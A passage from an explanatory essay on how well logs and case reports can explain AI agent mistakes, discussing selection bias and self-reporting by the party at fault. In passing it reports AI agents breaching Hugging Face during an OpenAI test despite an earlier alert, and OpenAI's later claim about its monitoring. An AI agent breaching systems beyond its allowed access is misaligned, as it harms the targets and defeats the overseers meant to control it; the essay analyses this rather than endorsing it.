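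A log this small would be less useful to the van firm. Like the metadata-only log described earlier, it would draw attention to the account manager's approval and omit the wrong lookup.

The car's record works better because the regulation defines in advance when the system must drive and when the driver must take over. Pressing "approve" on a customer lookup transfers responsibility much less clearly.

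### What case reports cannot show

Five or six incidents are too few to show how often agents fail or how often their logs are good enough. They are also an unusual selection. Lemkin had an audience for his complaint, Hugging Face noticed the intruder, and the Australian government learned of the access because OpenAI wrote to it. Mistakes that a good log clears up in ten minutes rarely make the news, and a mistake may never be discovered if there is no log.

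The party at fault often writes the report, or decides what others may read. OpenAI claims, for example, that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. Its staff had also received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the test continue, so an earlier alert might not have stopped the agents.

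None of these investigations compared similar incidents with and without a particular log, so they are weak evidence that a better log would have changed the outcome. We also can't learn much from them about office mistakes that nobody reports. A customer who is e-mailed someone else's balance may delete the message, leaving neither the firm nor the other customer with a reason to open the log.
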